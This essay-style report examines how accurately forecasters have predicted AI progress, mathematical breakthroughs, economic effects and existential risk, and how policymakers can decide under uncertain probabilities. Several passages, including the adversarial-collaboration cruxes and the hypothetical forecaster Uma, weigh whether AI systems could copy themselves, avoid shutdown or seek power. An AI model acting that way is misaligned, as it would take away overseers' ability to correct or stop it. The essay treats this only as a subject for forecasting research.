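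### Millennium Prize problems

The most striking errors have been in mathematics, where forecasters of every kind expected AI to take much longer to solve the most famous open problems.

| Who forecast | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Even odds of solving long-standing problems of this kind in about 27 years |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves one, or substantially helps, by 2040 |
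| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% chance that AI solves one in 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Autumn 2026 | 10% chance of another solution by the end of the year |

OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, after about 10,000 agents had worked on it largely autonomously for 88 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed a day later that it was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The superforecasters' 10% comes from Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, which adds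 that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Whether these proofs settle a forecasting question depends on its wording. LEAP's question, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a problem, and either proof meets that test. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. It requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge guided Claude's work, so his proof may never count. A question that depended on the prize itself would take even longer to resolve because, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute considers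 an award only after publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

LEAP's 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 because the score depends only on whether the event happened by 2040, not on how early it happened. It happened 14 years before that deadline. LEAP also asked about 2027 and 2030, and scoring all three dates would reveal errors in timing. Suppose Sam and Tara both say 60% by 2040, but Sam says 5% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, while Tara says 30% and 45%. After a proof in 2026, Sam's average Brier score is 0.57, which is worse than Tara's 0.32.

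Questions about dates also make forecasters seem to underestimate progress more than they do. Suppose a panel predicts ten breakthroughs, each with a median date of 2035. Any that have happened by 2026 came early, and any that will come late are still pending, so every visible error is in the same direction. This bias affects forecasts about the Olympiad and the Millennium problems, but not benchmark forecasts for a fixed date. Most of those benchmark forecasts were also too low, with SWE-bench Verified the main exception, so forecasters probably have underestimated progress in capability, though by less than the headlines about mathematics imply.

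### Growth, productivity and jobs

Forecasts of economic effects are much harder to grade. Most are for 2030 or later, and the figures available so far don't show whether the optimists or the sceptics are more accurate.

Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel's implies about 0.66. The small effect that Carollo and colleagues found fits Acemoglu better. But productivity growth varies from year to year for many other reasons. If those variations have a standard deviation of one percentage point, it takes about

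(1.96 × 1 / 0.59)² = 11 years

to tell the two estimates apart from productivity figures alone, which is longer than the decade they cover. Distinguishing Acemoglu's estimate from no effect at all would take almost 800 years.

Forecasts of economic growth have the same problem. The economists in the survey described in the previous section expected growth to average 2.0% through 2030 under slow AI progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Because annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, distinguishing between those averages takes about five years of data, so scoring the forecast should wait until the end of the decade.

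Growth can also rise because companies are building AI rather than because anyone is using it. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that AI-related equipment, software and services accounted for 92% of the increase in American demand in the first half of 2025. After allowing for what the economy would otherwise have done, he put AI's contribution at about half of growth. This is not evidence for the models in which AI raises growth by doing people's work, because building data centres raises a country's GDP that year even if the computers turn out to be useless.

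The same economists expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6% to 61.0% by 2030. It was 62% in February 2026, so more than a third of the expected fall had already happened. But this measure covers everyone aged 16 and over, so it would fall as the population ages even if AI had no effect. Murphy and colleagues cite several 2025 studies that found only small effects on total employment, along with evidence that AI may have contributed to a significant drop in entry-level hiring in the most exposed occupations.

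Hiring at technology companies shows how easily a forecast of effects can go wrong in either direction. People with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest companies in 2023 and 7% when LEAP asked about them in late 2025. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040. If AI caused the fall, much better AI would probably push the share lower. If high interest rates or overhiring caused it, the share could recover within a few years; it has been at 15% twice since 2019. Forecasting almost no change is sensible when the cause is unclear, but the share had just halved in about two years.

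The forecasts for 2025 give mixed evidence on whether forecasters underestimate how fast AI capabilities improve and overestimate how soon the effects follow. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version of this view, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Public concern partly supports the view, because respondents expected more of it than there was, some of them because they thought AI would already be disrupting the job market. Revenue is strong evidence against the view, because customers paid AI companies nearly twice as much as a very optimistic group had predicted. Forecasters therefore underestimated adoption as well as capability. It is too early to tell for growth, productivity and employment.

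Better data on adoption would allow forecasts to be scored sooner. The median LEAP expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and organisers could check progress towards that figure every year. The starting point is still uncertain. The survey showed panellists a figure of 2%, which the researchers who produced it later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6% for November 2024. The experts' forecast implies an elevenfold increase from the low end of that range, but less than a threefold increase from the high end.

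## Judging forecasts that cannot yet be checked

The forecasts scored in the previous section looked a few years ahead, but LEAP's experts have also forecast life expectancy in 2100. People making decisions now can't wait that long to find out who was right. Waiting wouldn't work at all for forecasts of human extinction. If organisers promised a prize in 2100 for the best forecast, they could pay it only if people survived, so the winning answer would be 0% whatever the true risk had been.

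Organisers also can't simply trust whoever did best on early questions, because accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute will score that tournament's next batch of questions in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. In the meantime, researchers have looked for other ways to judge long-run forecasts.

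### Predicting the other panel

In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. They pay each forecaster more the closer her answer is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to look hard for the truth, she should look hard for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

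*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what could go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these would be stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, they must do it too in order to win.

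To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices, temperatures and Covid cases. One group could win prizes for being close to the outcome, a second for being close to a panel of superforecasters' forecasts, and a third only by lottery. In the table, lower numbers mean smaller errors, measured in standard deviations from the third group's average.

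| What earned a prize | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for best guesses and slightly worse for full ranges. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the forecasters could all look up recent oil prices and temperatures, so they had an obvious common starting point close to the truth. Forecasts of AGI's consequences have no such starting point.

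A second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid with and without each of 13 policies or sets of policies. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2021, without any new policy, was about 110,000. By the end of September 2021, the country had reported almost 317,000 deaths for that year.

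The mathematics shows when the method rewards conformity. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right with weight α and about the prize with weight π, and both losses grow with the square of the distance. Her best answer is

(α × her own estimate + π × the answer she expects from others) / (α + π)

A forecaster offered a prize for predicting another team's median will answer honestly if she expects that team to reach the same estimate as she does. But an engineer at an AI company might put the chance of extinction at 20% and expect the other team's median to be 1%. If she cares equally about truth and the prize, she should answer 10.5%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her, she should answer 2.9%. Of the 19 Covid forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only 15%.

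Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. A larger team doesn't help with company secrets, which outsiders can't find, or with mistakes that both teams make. In 2022, someone who gave AI a 50% chance of Olympiad gold would have scored worse than someone who said 2% under reciprocal scoring against the superforecasters, and the error would have come to light only three years later.

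A variant used in work on relations between the United States and China suits AGI better. Forecasters predict what members of each of several schools of thought would say. An organiser could pay everyone for how accurately they predict the median forecasts of both a worried panel and a sceptical one. This would show who understands the view they reject, without paying anyone to adopt it.

### What an early answer is worth

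An *early indicator* is a near-term question whose answer should change a long-run forecast. Its value depends on how far the forecast would move.

Take Uma, an invented forecaster who gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. She considers two questions about 2030. One is whether an independent evaluator will have found an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The other is whether the American economy will be growing by more than 3% a year. She first estimates how likely a "yes" would be in a world heading for catastrophe and in one that isn't. Bayes' rule then gives her new forecast. For the first question, after a "yes", it is

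0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 28.6%

| | AI copies itself and avoids shutdown | Growth above 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" if catastrophe is coming | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of "yes" if it isn't | 50% | 35% |
| Overall chance of "yes" | 56% | 36% |
| Uma's forecast after "yes" | 28.6% | 22.2% |
| Uma's forecast after "no" | 9.1% | 18.8% |
| Average movement | 9.6 points | 1.6 points |

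The first question is six times as useful to her. She can't expect either question to make her more or less worried on average, because her two possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average 20%, which is her current forecast. If they averaged anything else, she should change her forecast now.

Percentage points are a poor measure of how much a question would inform someone who starts near zero, since moving from 1% to 3% triples the estimated risk but looks tiny. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute) instead compares a question with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. In its example, a worried person who starts at 25% would move to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened and to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who starts at 1% would move to 3.37% if a different event with the same chance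 happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. By the logarithmic score, the worried person's question would provide on average about 5% of the information the oracle would, and the sceptic's about 9%.

The answer to a question can change two people's forecasts a lot and still leave them equally far apart. A question can bring them closer on average only if they expect different answers. Suppose Viktor puts the risk at 20% and Wanda at 1%. Viktor thinks "yes" is 80% likely and would move to 24% after a "yes" and 4% after a "no". Wanda thinks "yes" is 10% likely and would move to 5.5% after a "yes" and 0.5% after a "no". Their 19-point gap would shrink to 18.5 points after a "yes" and 3.5 points after a "no". If the two answers are equally likely, the expected gap is 11 points. If both had given "yes" the same probability, and Viktor had stayed more worried than Wanda whatever the answer, they would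 have expected the gap to average 19 points.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute used these measures in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the Effective Altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

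Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed cruxes (questions whose answers could change their minds) that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

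| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI exceeds people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

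Neither group moved much towards the other, and not all of that movement came from argument. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, but the two groups would learn different things from the answer. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see a demonstration. The worried participants would be reassured if years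 of progress went by without one.

Near-term economic effects and many capability milestones were weak cruxes. Judging by the table, this is because both groups already expected AI to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work this century, so another benchmark record or a rise in productivity would fit either view. They disagreed about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The worried group's best questions were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

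This finding applies only to forecasts of existential catastrophe. For forecasts of growth, early economic data can be decisive, as news of fast adoption was for Ana and Ben in the first section's example. The study was also small, and its participants chose their cruxes only weeks after GPT-4 was released.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind among people one trusts suggests surprising news. Relying on peers in this way is reasonable for one person, but if everyone waits for everyone else, the group could miss the news.

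Early indicators also produce false alarms. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) illustrates the problem with rough curves based on earlier tournaments. To catch 84% of real threats, superforecasters have to accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 67%. To catch 99%, the rates rise to 90% and 96%, so skill makes little difference when almost every threat must be caught. The tournaments used events that had roughly a 10–90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers expect the benefits of training and selecting forecasters to fall towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

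### What interest rates imply

Investors who buy a thirty-year bond are betting on the distant future. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that bond prices therefore contain a forecast of transformative AI. Their measure is the *real interest rate*, the interest rate minus inflation.

People who lend money give up spending now in order to spend more later. If they expect to be much richer by then, an extra dollar will be worth less to them. If they expect to be dead, it will be worth nothing. In either case they would rather save less and borrow more, so lenders can charge a higher rate. The standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is roughly

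real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

Here θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Keeping θ at 1, with impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. Growth of 2% with a 10% yearly risk of extinction would give 13%.

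These rates assume that everyone is certain of what is coming. The effect is much smaller if they are uncertain. Suppose lenders see a 20% chance of either explosive growth or extinction well before a thirty-year bond matures. In either case the repayment would be almost worthless to them, so they will pay about 80% of the usual price. That discount raises the bond's annual yield by only about three-quarters of a percentage point.

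| Chance of explosive growth or extinction | Extra yearly interest on a 10-year bond | Extra yearly interest on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 17.5 points | 5.5 points |

In their original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong. The table suggests a weaker conclusion. Low rates show that investors as a whole were not confident of an upheaval, but they could easily have given it a 10% or 20% chance, because government borrowing or an ageing population can also move rates by half a point. The test is also insensitive to milder outcomes. If AI raised growth from 2.5% to 3.5%, as the median economist expects for 2050 under rapid progress, the rate would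 rise by about one point.

Chow and colleagues tested whether growth raises interest rates by comparing yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with each economy's later growth. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. The researchers found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. This supports the direction of the argument, but the data go back only two to four decades, the periods overlap, and none of these countries has ever grown at anything like 30% a year.

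Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable, but new goods might not. For example, someone who expects a treatment in 2045 that adds twenty years of healthy life may want to save for it, however rich she expects to be.

Workers who expect AI to take their jobs also have a reason to save more, which by itself would push interest rates down. Maresca (2025) models households that save strategically before transformative AI arrives, accepting lower returns from productive capital because they expect wealth itself to be valuable. In this model, expectations of AI still push rates up well before any breakthrough, so extra saving need not hide the signal in rates.

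Investors also have less reason to correct market prices that don't reflect the risk of extinction. An investor who foresees an economic boom can profit by betting on higher interest rates, but one who foresees extinction profits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make distant profits worth less today, and extinction would wipe them out.

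Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had still not shown up in interest rates by 31 March 2026, when Halperin discussed why in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Investors may have been slow to notice what AI can do, or they may have noticed and agreed with most economists that growth will change little.

### Forecasts scored after decades

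Old forecasts give some idea of how much to trust new ones. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts most often said it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older ones that had already failed. This is good evidence that expertise in AI did little to help people predict when AGI would arrive. It doesn't show that any particular date is too early, because a forecast of "in twenty years" will eventually be right if people keep repeating it. It also doesn't cover forecasts of AGI's consequences.

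Few old forecasts are easy to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many were too vague, and that for others the necessary data are secret, unreliable or no longer collected. Some were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and many of the people alive in 2000 had been born by 1980.

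*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how accuracy declines. In 1988 and 1997, 47 forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The "usual rate" rule gives every country the same probability, which is the rate at which such changes turned out to happen. The rule is hard to beat because no forecaster could have known that rate in advance.

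| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: usual rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: usual rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy declines partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five. The skill measure from the previous section allows for this by comparing forecasters with the rule. Based on these rounded scores, the nuclear specialists' skill was 67% at ten years and still 50% at 25. Skill on borders fell from 36% to 12%, and specialists did no better than anyone else.

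In their 25-year forecasts, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the physics and engineering of building a bomb are much better understood than the politics of secession. If that explains the specialists' accuracy, long-range forecasts of what AI systems can do may hold up better than forecasts of how societies will respond.

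Averaging several people's forecasts helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. Forecasters whose answers for the three periods were more consistent with each other also tended to be more accurate, so anyone running a panel can use consistency as some evidence of skill long before any outcome is known.

These results come from a small study with favourable questions. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, in a fairly calm period. Only three countries became nuclear powers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to round to the nearest 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. When the researchers extrapolated the trend in accuracy, it took just over 50 years for border forecasts to become no better than always answering 50%, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts were still better than that at 100 years. But always answering 50% is a very poor strategy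 for rare events, and a curve drawn through three points is weak evidence about the next 75 years.

Forecasts of nuclear war are the closest parallel to those of an AI catastrophe. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while other forecasters gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war in that decade, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. For longer periods, the two groups hardly differed. Specialists gave a 29% chance within 50 years and 40% within 100, and the others gave 30% and 42%. Knowing which group did better over the first 25 years therefore doesn't help estimate the risk of nuclear war by 2047 or 2097.

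## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave extinction caused by AI about eight times the probability that superforecasters did, and no early test has shown whose figure is closer to the truth. Governments still have to decide whether to restrict AI development, pay for safety research or do neither. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should leave such figures out of the decision.

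### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments, unlike private forecasters, have to justify themselves to people who disagree, because they limit what people may do. For example, a government might stop companies from releasing AI models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could supply the justification for such a limit in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

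An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. A different class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have tried extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

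No tested theory connects AI progress to loss of control. By contrast, scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike big enough to end civilisation, although nobody has ever seen one. They can work out how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests.

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only her own judgement. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave answers between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could reveal which forecasters exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing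 that she is the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

This thought experiment proves less than it seems to. It assumes questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so very few of them concern rare events. Organisers who asked only about rare events would catch her quickly. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. But a forecaster who passed that test might be good at judging earthquakes and bank failures while knowing nothing about AI.

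Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, which is plausible. They add that the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for a wrong answer of 0% gives unsure forecasters a reason to answer near the top of their range. This argument is weaker, because someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% does best by answering about 0.5%, the average of the two, and that is also the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

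### The number that nobody states

The usual reply is that a government can ignore the estimates but can't avoid acting on one. Suppose a measure costs 1 (say, $1 billion) and averts a loss of 20 if AI progress is rapid. It pays for itself on average if

probability of rapid progress × 20 > 1

which means a probability above 5%. A government that rejects the measure as poor value is betting that the chance is lower, even if no minister ever says so. (It could also reject the measure for reasons that have nothing to do with probability, such as fairness.)

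Narayanan and Kapoor rely on unstated probabilities too. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which requires comparing the risk with and without restrictions. A reader commenting on their essay objects that someone who can't tell how large the risk is can't be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, while the commenter wants policies that also help if it is high.

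Their best defence is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This principle is reasonable for a ban on AI development, but it gives little reason to oppose a cheap measure that restricts nobody, such as paying for independent tests of AI models.

Another commenter raises a problem for both sides. The probability of an asteroid strike describes what will happen if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, so it can be used to judge what deflection is worth. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. An expert who gives a "10% risk" could be assuming today's safety work, much more of it or none. The commenter concludes that such probabilities are useless for policy, but asking experts how much a particular measure would reduce the risk avoids much of the difficulty. If one expert thinks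 a measure would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, and another thinks it would cut it from 2% to 1%, they agree that it would lower the risk by one percentage point.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median of 5% can't by itself justify halting AI development. They consider forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects more achievable, and useful for lower-stakes policies, but forecasts of 30% economic growth have almost as few past cases to draw on as forecasts of extinction. Their critics are right that decisions about risk involve probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down, but that doesn't make any published figure trustworthy.

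### What more experts cannot fix

A larger panel would not solve three of the problems with these forecasts.

One reason to distrust the probabilities is that experts can give them only to outcomes that someone has listed. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) concludes that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but that exploring many possible futures can reduce surprises. He thinks workshops and role-playing exercises are perhaps the most promising way to do this, provided they are realistic and draw on data.

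Organisers can estimate how incomplete a list of outcomes is with a formula that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a panel's members mention possible outcomes 100 times in all, and eight outcomes come up only once. The chance that the next mention will be new is then about 8%. With enough experts, this figure should fall close to zero, but the list would still omit any outcome that depends on an invention nobody has imagined.

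A low estimate can also be wrong for a reason nobody has thought of. Suppose a careful calculation puts a risk at one in a million. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the risk is 1%. The possible mistake adds

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10 in a million

which is ten times the calculated risk. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that this kind of error often dominates when a disaster is improbable but very serious. They accept his point but add that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so the final figure is still a guess.

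Models can also all be wrong in the same way, which is the extreme case of correlated experts. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from economics. Standard forecasts, such as Acemoglu's, leave out AI's effects on a society's shared knowledge. If people rely on AI and stop working things out for themselves, that knowledge might shrink, and productivity could suffer years later. If this took half a percentage point off annual growth, the average of a hundred such forecasts would still be half a point too high.

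Nobody has yet measured whether the effect exists or is that large. Until someone does, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* recommends reporting the possible paths and what each depends on, without a headline number. Sarma and colleagues recommend building competing models with different structures and paying "red teams" to look for ways the leading forecasts could fail. Both methods should expose some of the errors that forecasters share, but only those that someone outside their usual circle can think of.

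Third, forecasts can change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips steadily improve became a target for the industry. Sarma and colleagues quote him calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that fell behind that pace would lose to its rivals. Forecasts of early AGI may likewise attract the money and talent that bring it sooner.

A warning can prevent the thing it predicts. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if the government does nothing and a 2% chance if it acts, and the government will act only if the official forecast is 10% or higher. Any forecast of 10% or higher then lowers the true chance to 2%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 20%, so no single published number can be correct. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing both conditional forecasts, 20% without action and 2% with it, which stay correct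 whatever the government does.

### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has long had to report weak evidence alongside strong evidence. It uses two separate scales. *Likelihood* describes how probable an outcome is, in words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. *Confidence* describes how well supported a finding is. According to *ClimateX* (2023), confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quantity and quality of the evidence and on how far scientists agree.

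The two scales, probability and confidence, measure different things. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and someone who knows nothing about two boxers might give each a 50% chance of winning. She should have high confidence in the first figure and very low confidence in the second, because one look at the boxers could change it completely. Forecasts of AGI's consequences are more like the boxing forecast. LEAP's experts estimated that if AI progress is rapid, there is a one-in-ten chance that growth in rich countries will be 10% or more in 2050. Adding "low confidence" would warn a finance ministry that this estimate could easily change.

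IPCC authors leave most "very low confidence" statements out of their final reports because there is too little evidence for them, according to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025). This practice would work badly for AGI forecasts, since it might leave out the dangers that most worry people. A government would want to know about a danger it could guard against cheaply, even if there were little evidence for it.

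An AI developer can present a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a diagram that separately shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. The same approach would suit Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. He reasons carefully, but there is little direct evidence for several steps and experts disagree about most of them, and readers can't learn any of this from his 5% estimate alone.

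The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write to inform governments, also has to deal with disagreement. The 75 experts who contributed to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) often took no confident position, because a scientific consensus was still forming. In the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), 96 experts said they still disagreed on questions both minor and major. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is now robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and from AI's use in finding software flaws, while evidence about risks from future, more capable systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The 2026 edition also lists the gaps that researchers need to fill where uncertainty remains high.

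Experts disagree about the effect on jobs, Computer Weekly reports. Some expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others expect widespread adoption to reduce employment and wages significantly. Early evidence suggests that junior positions in fields such as writing and translation are most at risk.

This treatment is honest, and knowing what kind of evidence supports each risk is useful. But saying that some experts expect one thing and some another doesn't show how many are on each side or how sure they are. Avin warns that disagreement between experts can paralyse their audience, and that people can exploit this. One response is to check whether the disagreement affects the decision.

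### Where the disagreement matters

In a comment on the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, a researcher on the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project proposes starting with the decision and finding the probability of disaster at which it would change. People in policy discussions mostly want to know the probability because it affects how much they would give up to reduce it.

For the measure that costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, that threshold is 5%. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, a quarter of the economists gave rapid AI progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Both figures are above 5%, although the second is three times the first. At least three-quarters of the economists should therefore support the measure, and most of their disagreement only affects how large a net benefit they expect from it.

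Other measures may avert less. The table shows the average gain after subtracting the cost of 1.

| Loss averted if progress is rapid | Threshold | Gain at 6.7% (lower quartile) | Gain at 10% (median) | Gain at 20% (upper quartile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | +0.34 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| 8 | 12.5% | −0.46 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 25% | −0.73 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

If the measure averts only 8, the decision depends on which economists are right. The median economist should reject the measure, but at least a quarter of the economists should support it. Better forecasts of AI progress would then be worth paying for. If the measure averts only 4, at least three-quarters should reject it, and better forecasts would again matter less.

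The size of the averted loss is also uncertain. An economist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance but thinks the measure would avert a loss of only 4 should reject it, while one who gives a 6.7% chance and thinks it would avert a loss of 20 should support it. Since the economists in this survey disagreed much more about AI's effects than about its progress, the government would probably learn more by asking them about the size of the averted loss than about the probability of rapid progress.

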